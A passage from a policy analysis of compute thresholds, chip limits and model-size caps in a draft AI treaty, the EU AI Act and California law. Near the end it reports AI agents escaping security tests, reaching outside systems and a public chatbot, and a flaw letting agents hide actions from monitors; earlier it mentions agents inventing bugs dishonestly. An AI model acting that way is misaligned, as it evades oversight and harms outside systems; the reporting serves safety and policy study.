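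A developer can make a change to activations permanent without any training. Steering adds the same numbers to h every time, so a developer could write them into the model's file as a constant that the layer always adds. A developer could also build in an ablation by removing one direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. These edits change the weights without optimising them, so the draft's definition probably would not apply. A drafter could extend it to any change in the weights. That would cover the edited file but not a program that makes the same change to activations each time the model runs, even though the output is the same.

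Prompting and agent software also fall outside the definition. Agent software calls a model repeatedly, gives it the results of tools such as a web search, and keeps notes between calls. Such methods can improve results considerably without any training. For example, taking the most common of several answers improved R1-Zero's results.

Part of the explanation is that a model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do before it produces a token. Each token it writes gives it another pass through the layers, with the earlier steps available to read. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence for this in their ablations, which reduced Sonnet 4.5's performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its working.

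A regulator could set a limit that counts all computation, including ordinary use, but it would mostly affect customers. If a million people each received a thousand tokens a day from DeepSeek-V3, serving them would use 10^22 FLOP in 135 days. The probing experiment with 10,000 prompts would use as much compute as about fifteen minutes of that service.

### Safety research during a halt

If governments stopped the training of stronger models, they would still have to decide whether researchers could experiment on the strongest existing ones. People who favour continued access argue that safety methods must be tested on the models they are meant for, because a method that works on a weak model may fail on a strong one. The experiments with insecure code support this concern, because some small models showed almost none of the misalignment that appeared in larger ones. If a method had a one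 in four chance of failing with each new generation of models, the chance that it still worked after four generations without a test would be about 32 per cent.

Some supporters of a halt argue that if researchers have to recheck a method on every new model, they may discover a failure only once a dangerous model exists. They would rather use the halt to find methods that come with a convincing explanation of why they should work on models nobody has built yet. Researchers can test such an explanation without a frontier model, by using it to make a prediction from a model with one billion parameters and checking that prediction on one with thirty billion. An explanation that fails this test is unlikely to hold for much stronger models.

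This reply is persuasive about future models, but companies would still be running existing ones during a halt. Someone who wants to know whether Opus 4.5 hides its suspicion of a test has to examine Opus 4.5, since a general theory would not show what that model learned. The need to audit existing models is therefore a good argument for access to current checkpoints, but not for training new ones. A company can provide this access without handing over the weights by letting outside researchers run such experiments on its servers.

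People also disagree about what happens to the findings. Knowing how a model reasons may help developers build a more capable one, and the workspace study led to a new training method. Gurnee and colleagues expected that if a model reasons with the same directions it uses to produce text, changing the text it would produce about a situation would also change how it reasons in that situation.

To test this, they took 10,000 partly finished tasks, interrupted each one with a question such as what the most honest next step would be, and fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 on thoughtful answers to those questions. They then tested the model without interrupting it. On tasks where an AI agent had invented a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, so the training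 seems to have worked by changing the model's internal state in the way they expected.

Gurnee and colleagues call this a general-purpose technique for shaping a model's internal thoughts. A developer could try the same procedure with questions about planning or mathematics instead of honesty. If each example had 10,000 tokens, training a model with 37 billion active parameters on all of them would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, far below the treaty's monitoring threshold.

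Defenders of the research can answer that the method made a model more honest, and that nobody has shown it makes one more capable. Nanda did not think the method needed the workspace theory, since other ideas about how models work could have suggested it. The safety benefits are also more direct. The lens showed "fake" and "injection" while Opus 4.5 was reading fabricated search results that it never mentioned in its reply. Nanda says he would not have thought of that explanation on a first reading. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting explanations, though with many false alarms, and less useful for confirming them.

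On this evidence, the risk to a halt comes mainly from the training methods that such findings suggest, and less from the probing and ablation. A government could allow the experiments and restrict the methods, as Article VIII of the draft treaty tries to do. That would be awkward for work like the workspace study, which both explains how the model reasons and gives a method for changing it.

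## Counting earlier compute: the EU and California rules

Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers have duties, not to ban research. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a company that offers a very large model must test it for serious risks but may continue training. These laws are still useful to anyone drafting a research ceiling, because legislators and regulators have had to decide how to treat a model that one company trains and another modifies.

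Under the EU's rule, whoever modifies a model takes on duties only if the new compute is large relative to the inherited compute. California's SB 53 counts the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning together toward a threshold of 10^26 operations. An outsider who starts from a checkpoint with more inherited compute can therefore add more before reaching the EU's threshold, but less before reaching California's.

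### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The provider, usually the company that develops the model and offers it in the EU under its own name, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed under the Act to pose a systemic risk, and its provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

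Neither number is decisive by itself. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact match theirs. The Act also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". An unreleased experiment therefore creates no duties, however much compute it uses. However, uploading the weights to a public repository can count as placing the model on the market.

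The Commission's draft of April 2025 had proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The draft treaty would begin monitoring at the same level. The Commission raised its threshold after deciding that the smaller models among its examples, which academic groups and research non-profits had trained, were not typical of what the Act should cover.

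### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used compute "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model".

The Commission chose a proportion because training on a given amount of text takes more compute with a larger model. The usual formula shows the effect:

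New FLOP ÷ original FLOP ≈ (6 × N × D_new) ÷ (6 × N × D_original) = D_new ÷ D_original

The number of parameters cancels out, so a modifier crosses the threshold after training on a third as much text as the original developer used. That would be about 4.9 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3. For the model s1 was built on, it would be 6 trillion, about 250,000 times as many as s1 used. The draft treaty's fixed limit is the same for models of every size.

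In practice, the rule covers only something close to a second pretraining run. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. But the law asks how much the model changed, and the experiments with s1 and insecure code showed that a tiny fraction of a model's original compute can change it a great deal. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could decide that a smaller modification made someone a provider, which a researcher would find hard to predict before training.

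A modifier who does become a provider must document only the modification and the new training data. But if the original model posed a systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties.

By contrast, the Commission treats everything the original developer does after the start of the main pretraining run as part of the same model's life, so all of that compute goes into one total. Suppose a company trains a model with 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the systemic-risk threshold. If the company then trains it with another 10^23 FLOP, its total is 1.009 × 10^25 FLOP and it must notify the Commission. If an outsider does the extra training instead, the resulting model could be identical, but the outsider does not become a provider because the addition is only 1 per cent of the original compute.

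The guidelines also have no rule for a model that several companies modify in turn. Three companies could each add 30 per cent of the original compute, almost doubling the total, and none would exceed the one-third threshold.

### When nobody outside knows the original figure

A modifier often cannot calculate a third of the original compute because the developer has not disclosed it. If the modifier cannot reasonably know or estimate the figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) for a model with systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) for any other general-purpose model.

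This fallback can be much stricter than the ordinary rule. DeepSeek published enough information to estimate DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute, so an outsider could add about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to the model before becoming a provider. If DeepSeek had kept that information secret, and the model did not count as a systemic risk, the allowance would have been 33 times smaller. Repeating R1-Zero's training on such a model would then subject an outsider to a provider's duties if the training compute is estimated from chip-hours, but not if it is estimated from token counts.

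### What the EU adds up

For a model below the systemic-risk level, the guidelines count only the compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model has crossed 10^25 FLOP, they use a broader total that includes pretraining, fine-tuning, and generating training data. As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

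The compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training data written by a model, counts towards this total unless the data is publicly accessible. Rejected attempts count too, so if a model writes a hundred answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the total includes the compute for all hundred.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can make a large difference to the total. If a developer generates answers with a model the same size as the one being trained and keeps one in ten, generation takes twenty operations per active parameter for every token kept, more than three times what a single training pass uses on that token. The draft treaty would not count this compute when generation and training are separate steps. The EU's exception for public data has a practical basis, since nobody can reliably tell public synthetic text from other text online. As written,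 though, it would let a developer reduce the counted total by publishing the data.

The guidelines exclude evaluations and other purely diagnostic work, the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation, and exploratory research that improves later models only through what people learn from it. A research ceiling is meant to limit that exploratory research, so a drafter could not adopt the EU's total unchanged.

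A provider who merges existing models, or starts a new model from existing weights, must count the compute that produced those weights. This wording could also describe ordinary fine-tuning, but the guidelines have a separate section on modifiers, so the most natural reading is that the one-third test applies first. An outsider who added 3 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^24 would meet that test, and the combined 1.1 × 10^25 would then presumably trigger the systemic-risk duties as well.

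The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission has said it will base enforcement on the guidelines, and it has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers three weeks later. The one-third rule does not appear to have changed. In late August the Commission still listed the July 2025 guidelines on its website, and according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the July 2026 amendments did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models.

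### California's two approaches

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. As Pistillo and Villalobos explain, a "covered model" was one whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model if it took at least "three times 10^25 integer or floating-point operations" and cost more than $10 million. With less fine-tuning than that, the result was only a "covered model derivative".

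California's fine-tuning threshold was fixed at 3 × 10^25 operations. That was 30 per cent of the original compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the EU's one-third, but only 3 per cent for a model trained with 10^27. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate of about $100 million for a training run of 10^26 operations. At that price, fine-tuning at the threshold would have cost about $30 million, so the $10 million condition would have made little difference until computing became much cheaper.

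Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that the bill apparently would not have counted fine-tuning at all if the starting model was not already covered. A developer could therefore have stopped pretraining just short of 10^26 FLOP and called the rest of the training fine-tuning.

SB 53's cumulative count closes that gap for a company that trains and fine-tunes its own model. For someone who modifies another company's model, the result depends on whether the total includes that company's compute. If it does, an outsider's allowances compare with the EU's as follows.

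| Starting model | Inherited compute | New compute allowed by the EU's one-third rule | New compute before the sum reaches 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| Hypothetical checkpoint | 9.99 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^23 |

The EU's allowance for further training rises with the compute already used to train a checkpoint, while California's falls. The two are equal for a checkpoint trained with 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, to which an outsider could add 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP under either rule. California counts earlier and new compute together, so a checkpoint above 10^26 FLOP has no allowance left, and training even a small adapter would produce a model over the threshold. This would matter far more if the threshold were a ban.

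If only the modifier's own compute counted, an outsider could instead add as many as 10^26 operations to any checkpoint. The counted total would be a poor measure of the resulting model's abilities, because it would omit the training that produced most of them.

### The same run under each rule

The hypothetical checkpoint shows how much the rules can differ. Suppose a laboratory obtains the weights of a model trained with 9.99 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning. That is the most the draft treaty would allow for post-training, and 0.1 per cent of the compute already used to train the model. At the price Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the reinforcement learning would cost about $100,000.

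| Rule | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU, original compute known | 10^23 with 3.3 × 10^25 | The laboratory does not become a provider |
| EU, original compute unknown | 10^23 with 3.3 × 10^24 | The laboratory does not become a provider |
| EU, original developer does the training | 10^26 with 10^25 | The developer already had systemic-risk duties |
| SB 1047 | Starting model of 9.99 × 10^25 with 10^26 | Not a covered model |
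| SB 53, if the original run counts | 10^26 with 10^26 | Exactly at the threshold |
| SB 53, if only the laboratory's compute counts | 10^23 with 10^26 | Far below the threshold |

The sum is exactly 10^26 operations, so a threshold that applied only above that number, as SB 1047's did, would not cover the model. With slightly more training, the laboratory's model would exceed the threshold, even though somebody else had supplied almost all the compute.

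Nobody can measure training compute that finely. The EU's guidelines accept estimates within 30 per cent of the true figure. For a model of this size, that margin is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 300 times what the laboratory added. The guidelines also ask providers to report only two significant figures, and to that precision the model was at 1.0 × 10^26 before the laboratory added any compute. A regulator who summed the earlier and added compute would therefore need a rule for small additions near the threshold, such as ignoring those smaller than the likely error in the original estimate.

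### Deciding when fine-tuning should count

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before the Commission issued its guidelines. At the time, the American executive order on AI required developers to report models above 10^26 operations but didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. They worried that a developer might train a model to just under the threshold, then continue with general-purpose data and call it fine-tuning. The resulting model could match one trained past the threshold in a single run, without the developer having the same duties.

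They considered adding up all compute, as the EU's Act does for a model's own developer, but thought this would cover too much. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of pretraining compute and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. At the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, which is more than regulators could realistically track.

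Their alternative, counting fine-tuning only above 15 per cent of the original compute, comes from a statistical argument. Using data from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, they assume that a model's error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15. Errors in that study varied by about 1 per cent through chance, so they look for a fall of 2 per cent to be confident that a model has improved. The compute needed is

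0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4 per cent more than the original. By the same formula, the EU's one-third would lower the error by about 4 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. In the earlier fit by Kaplan and colleagues, where ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11 per cent, a 2 per cent improvement would take about 50 per cent more compute. With either exponent, the calculation finds the smallest improvement that can be distinguished from chance when new training resembles the old, not the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Carefully chosen data can produce larger improvements with less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos note a method that greatly improved performance on particular tasks with between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the pretraining compute. The laboratory's 10^23 FLOP is at the bottom of that range.

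Unlike the EU's rule, theirs applies to the total of successive rounds of fine-tuning, so a developer could not avoid it by splitting one long run into several short ones. But it would create a new gap just above the threshold, because someone could add almost 15 per cent to the checkpoint of 9.99 × 10^25, reaching about 1.15 × 10^26 operations, before any of the addition counted.

### Reusing and enlarging models

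A developer can also save compute by using an existing model to train a new one. Besides distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos discuss reinforcement learning techniques in which a trained system demonstrates a task or gives a new system a head start. In one experiment, the new system needed about a tenth as many steps to match one trained from scratch. In another, reuse saved a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the old system, but only 2 to 5 when it was to surpass it.

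They propose lowering the threshold tenfold for models made in these ways, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The evidence for a factor of ten is mixed. Some of it measures how much smaller a student is than its teacher, rather than how much compute its training saved. In one comparison they include, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less training compute, a factor of only 2.5.

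Their other proposal would apply the same duties to a student model as to its teacher whenever the teacher exceeds the threshold. It targets a company that trains a very large model, never releases it, and sells a smaller one that has learned from it. But the rule would also cover someone who used a few hundred answers from a large model to train a model.

The Commission later chose a narrower rule. Providers must count the compute a teacher model used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. This avoids the problem for small users, but it leaves the loophole that worried Pistillo and Villalobos, in which a developer trains a model using an unreleased teacher.

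In model expansion, a more direct form of reuse, a developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and then trains the enlarged version. Pistillo and Villalobos cite compute savings of 20 to 76 per cent over training a model of the same size from scratch. They suggest halving the threshold for expanded models, or lowering it to about a fifth of its current level to allow for the largest savings. Under the EU's guidelines, the developer would include the smaller model's training compute in the total but would not adjust for the savings.

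### Missing records

All of these rules, except one that counts only new compute, require knowing how much compute went into the starting model. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that estimates are unavailable for many models, so their counts of models above each threshold may be too low. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson expected companies to find it fairly easy to tell whether the rules cover their models. That may be true of a company that trained its own model, but an outsider depends on what the developer has published.

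The number of models near the higher thresholds is also growing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 in April 2025. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. These forecasts leave out modified versions, so a law that counted every fine-tuned copy as a new model could cover many more.

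An outsider with the weights can count a model's parameters but not the tokens it was trained on, and anyone who uses it through a company's servers may know neither. The EU's fallback substitutes a fixed number for the unknown original training compute. That works for a test of proportion, which only checks whether the modification was large. There is no equally simple substitute when a rule adds the original compute to the compute used for the modification, because the missing number is most of the total. A regulator could require developers to publish a compute figure with every model they release, but this would not help with models already in circulation whose developers kept no usable records or have since shut down.

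## Capping the size of the model: the sixteen-chip limit

A rule that adds earlier compute to new compute requires records that many developers never published. A model's size is easier to establish, because anyone with the weights can count the parameters. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets no explicit cap on model size, but its limit on chips outside monitored facilities has a similar effect on anyone who wants to work without inspectors.

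### What the limit covers

Under the draft, a cluster with more computing speed than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, or more than 1,280 GB of memory on its AI chips, must be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. The memory figure is sixteen times the 80 GB on one H100. Chips form a single cluster if they share a site, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on one job.

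On newer chips, the memory limit can apply first. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 but has 141 GB of memory, so ten of them exceed the memory limit while staying well within the limit on speed.

Scher and colleagues chose the limit on speed to make illegal training impractically slow. They estimate that sixteen H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The memory limit is meant instead to stop people from spreading one training run over several small clusters in different places. Usually in such a run, each cluster holds its own copy of the model, because the connections between sites are too slow to pass every layer's results between them. Limiting each cluster's memory therefore limits the size of the model they can train together. It also limits the size of the finished model that a researcher with only one cluster can study.

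Research on a larger model would still be legal in a monitored facility. But the operator might have to declare what its chips were doing, and the agency could rerun some of the work to check. The agency could also restrict the chips' speed or the connections between them, to make it easier to tell inference from training. These restrictions could obstruct small fine-tuning runs that the treaty allows.

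### How large a model fits

A weight stored at 8 bits takes one byte, so DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take 671 GB, a little over half the limit. At 16 bits they take 1,342 GB, which is slightly over the limit.

Training all the weights takes far more memory. For each weight, the conventional method stores a 16-bit copy and a 16-bit correction (2 bytes each), a more precise 32-bit copy (4 bytes), and two running averages of past corrections (4 bytes each). That adds up to 16 bytes per parameter, not counting activations. The table gives the totals for DeepSeek-V3 and for Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025.

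| Use | Bytes per parameter | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | Largest model within 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running at 16 bits | 2 | 1,342 GB | 2,000 GB | 640 billion parameters |
| Running at 8 bits | 1 | 671 GB | 1,000 GB | 1.28 trillion |
| Running at 4 bits | 0.5 | 336 GB | 500 GB | 2.56 trillion |
| Training all the weights | 16 | 10,700 GB | 16,000 GB | 80 billion |

Training an adapter avoids most of the extra memory, because the frozen weights need no gradients or optimizer state. An adapter with a billion parameters takes about 16 GB. Some activations must also be kept for the backward pass. Saving only the residual stream between DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers and recalculating the rest takes less than 1 MB per token, or about 14 GB for sixteen examples of a thousand tokens each. With the weights at 8 bits, the whole experiment takes about 700 GB of memory.

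Most of the experiments in earlier sections would fit within the limit too. Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 on exactly sixteen H100s, and training its 32 billion parameters took about 512 GB of memory. Neel Nanda's team built its lens for a 397-billion-parameter model on eight H200s, which have 1,128 GB between them. Training all of DeepSeek-V3's weights conventionally would require at least 135 H100s for the memory alone. Repeating R1-Zero would also be very slow, because its 101,000 chip-hours would take almost nine months on sixteen chips.

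Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit might have to come down, for example to eight H100s. The memory limit would then presumably fall to 640 GB, so DeepSeek-V3 would still fit at 4 bits but no longer at 8.

### Lower precision and ordinary memory

Storing weights at 4 bits instead of 8 doubles the size of model that fits. The draft adjusts for low-precision arithmetic when it counts FLOP and rates a chip's speed, but makes no such adjustment for memory. Rounding the weights changes the model slightly, so a researcher who probes a 4-bit copy should check that the result also holds for the original. Lower precision helps less in training. Keeping the two running averages at 8 bits and dropping the 32-bit copy cuts the total from 16 bytes per parameter to 6, but DeepSeek-V3 would still need about 4,000 GB.

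Moving data to ordinary memory loosens the limit much more, because the draft counts only memory on the AI chips. A probing experiment can run one layer at a time. The researcher loads the first layer, passes every prompt through it, saves the results in ordinary memory, and then loads the second layer in place of the first. An average layer of DeepSeek-V3 takes 11 GB at 8 bits, so a single H100 is enough. For 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens, the saved results would take about 143 GB, and the arithmetic would take half an hour at 40 per cent of the chip's peak speed. The memory limit therefore barely restricts the size of model that someone can probe this way.

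The same method works for training all the weights, but each update then has to move many terabytes. Sixteen H100s can together read about 1 TB a second from ordinary memory, so moving 20 TB takes about twenty seconds. Even if slower disks made that ten times longer, fifty updates would take about three hours. That pace would be far too slow for pretraining but tolerable for fine-tuning on a thousand examples.

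The memory limit hinders reinforcement learning most, because the model has to go through all its layers again for every token it writes. A researcher with one H100 would need about ten seconds to load DeepSeek-V3's weights for each new token, or almost a day for a batch of answers 8,000 tokens long. R1-Zero's training used 10,400 batches, which would take about 28 years at that rate. The limit hinders fine-tuning less, and probing least. That ordering suits a treaty meant to restrict capability gains more than the study of existing models, although its drafters were aiming at distributed training.

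Enforcing the limit depends on finding the clusters that break it. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that detecting hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to become unmanageable as the permitted cluster shrinks. They cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of the remaining chips have no known owner. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, which a determined group could also use to run a compressed model.

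### Choosing a measure of size

A legislator who wanted to cap model size explicitly would have to define size, because the obvious measures rank the same four open-weight models in quite different orders.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Training compute, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 671 GB | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 405 GB | 3.8 × 10^25 |
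| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 117 billion | 5 billion | 117 GB | About 5 × 10^24 |
| s1 | 32 billion | 32 billion | 32 GB | 3.5 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek-V3 has the most total parameters and the least training compute, though its compute is too close to s1's to rank the two with confidence. A cap of 500 billion total parameters would forbid work on DeepSeek-V3 and allow it on Llama 3.1 405B. A cap of 100 billion active parameters would do the opposite.

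Total parameters are the easiest measure to check, since an inspector can read the number from the file, but they exaggerate the size of a mixture-of-experts model. Active parameters understate it, and a developer could add experts while staying under a cap on active parameters, as long as the model didn't use more of them at once. The geometric mean of the two counts matched the fine-tuning results of O'Neill and colleagues, but that evidence comes from too few models to support a law.

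Memory has a practical advantage over both, because an inspector can check the hardware without knowing which model it runs. But DeepSeek-V3 can take between 336 GB and 1,342 GB of memory, depending on precision, and offloading weakens the measure further.

Measuring the checkpoint's training compute would identify a small model that had received unusually heavy training, such as gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues estimate that model's training compute at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but such figures are uncertain. At six operations per active parameter per token, this estimate would mean training on more than 160 trillion tokens, eleven times as many as were used for DeepSeek-V3. Either the estimate is too high or much of the compute went into something other than ordinary pretraining.

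More compute does not always mean a better model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than it used for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which many people found disappointing. A cap based on pretraining compute could therefore have forbidden experiments on GPT-4.5 and allowed them on GPT-5. Including reinforcement learning compute would narrow the gap, but OpenAI has not published the figures.

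None of these measures accounts well for distillation. The s1 model has the same parameter count and memory use as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and almost the same training compute, yet it solved about twice as many of the AIME problems. Most of the improvement came from another company's model, whose size and training compute do not appear in any of the columns.

The remaining option is a limit based on measured capability. Scher and colleagues rejected this as a limit on training because nobody can predict a new model's abilities. The objection is weaker for experiments on existing models, because a regulator can test a checkpoint before deciding who may train it further.

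But a model's score depends on how it is run as well as on its weights. Budget forcing raised s1's AIME score without changing its weights. An experiment can also turn a permitted model into a forbidden one, as fine-tuning on a thousand examples might have done if the cap had been an AIME score of 40. A regulator would have to set the cap well below the level that caused concern, or test the model again after each substantial change.

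### Why a size cap loses force

Any cap on parameters or memory also weakens as smaller models improve. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, measured how quickly this has happened. He collected results for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests, including mathematics, science and following instructions. For each date, he took the models that had passed a given average score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For a score of 35 per cent, that size fell about tenfold in a year, and it also fell for the other scores he checked. Meta's Llama models show the same trend, with small, medium and large versions coming close to a common score of about 45 per cent.

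If the tenfold rate continued, an ability that now needs a model of 1.28 trillion parameters, the most that fits under the treaty's limit at 8 bits, would need 128 billion after one year and about 13 billion after two. There are good reasons to doubt this projection. The best model on the leaderboard scored only 52 per cent, so the data provide little evidence about frontier systems, and Puri warns that some developers may have tuned their models to do well on the tests. Many small models also learn from larger ones, as s1 did, so they might improve more slowly if a treaty stopped the training of stronger large models.

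The evidence on actual uses casts more doubt on a size cap. Puri estimated the computing power needed for several kinds of harmful campaign, including disinformation, targeted email fraud and voice cloning, using models below 30 billion parameters. Ten Nvidia V100s, an older chip sold second-hand, could have met even his highest estimates. He acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models this small are good enough for every campaign, but he cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human comparison group.

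Regulators could lower the cap every year to keep up, but a limit on chips low enough to stop the harmful campaigns would also stop much ordinary commercial and academic work. Puri found that this work, such as training recommendation systems or predicting protein structures, needs more compute than the campaigns do.

Researchers also benefit as models shrink. A cap that keeps them from using today's largest models restricts them less if, two years later, they can study the same abilities in a model that fits under the cap. This helps only with abilities that carry over to small models. Emergent misalignment was often much weaker in small models, even with the same training data.

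### Rules tied to particular models

In 2026 two AI companies temporarily stopped some of their own research to keep their models from attacking outside systems. They were not trying to slow progress, and no law required them to stop. These pauses include a few examples of limits that depend on the model or the kind of work instead of FLOP.

The first pauses came after OpenAI models escaped from a security test in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it carried out smaller training runs and evaluations. It restarted the large run on 28 August, as it later reported in *Path to Astra*.

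Anthropic's pause was narrower. The company announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had suspended for several weeks some higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had reached real outside systems.

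These August measures would hardly have affected the small experiments in earlier sections, which included training an adapter on a thousand examples without reinforcement learning and probing a model without training it. OpenAI continued smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour before starting the largest one. A government that capped large runs might allow small ones for the same reason.

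OpenAI's next pause covered much more. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes its subsequent decision to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its "most capable models". The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and made further attempts to break its own defences. According to Qianlong, ChatGPT and the service for outside developers continued as normal.

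This pause had no minimum compute threshold, but its wording leaves the scope unclear. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI stopped all training of these models, including fine-tuning on a thousand examples. If it applies to all three activities, fine-tuning on written answers could have continued. Either way, recording activations while the model read a text would probably have been allowed, but an experiment on how the model behaves with a web browser would not. A law would have to resolve this ambiguity and either name the "most capable models" or give a test for identifying them.

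OpenAI's August post contains a more precise version, which requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models "of Sol capability or higher". Sol is an earlier OpenAI model. Using a fixed reference model avoids some of the trouble with parameter counts, because the rule would cover a small model that became as capable as Sol. A rule for the "most capable models" would stop covering older models as stronger ones appeared, although the older models would be no safer than before. Both versions require someone to compare models, and OpenAI can do that for its own models more easily than a regulator could for everyone's.

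The monitoring relies on probing. Detectors read the model's internal activations at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated checks, which also examine the model's written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute being monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that written reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims, which is a reason to read the activations too. A rule that banned all experiments on the strongest models would make such detectors harder to develop.

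OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, eleven days after the September pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems, and some agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. A pause required by law would need an exception for tests like these, because they use AI agents with tools and the decision to end the pause depends on their results.

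OpenAI did not resume the run that had caused the incident, and it now trains its frontier models without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that this restriction will remain until the company is satisfied with its safeguards. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, disclosed further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that neither organisation had verified the fixes.

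## Controlling the weights: the US export rule of January 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic could pause research on particular models because they held the weights. A government could also control research by deciding who may have a frontier model's weights, instead of measuring what people do with them. The United States tried a version of this in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued a rule requiring licences to export some model weights. It abandoned the policy before companies had to comply. But the rule's text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), deals with several problems that treaty drafters would also face.

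### What the rule covered

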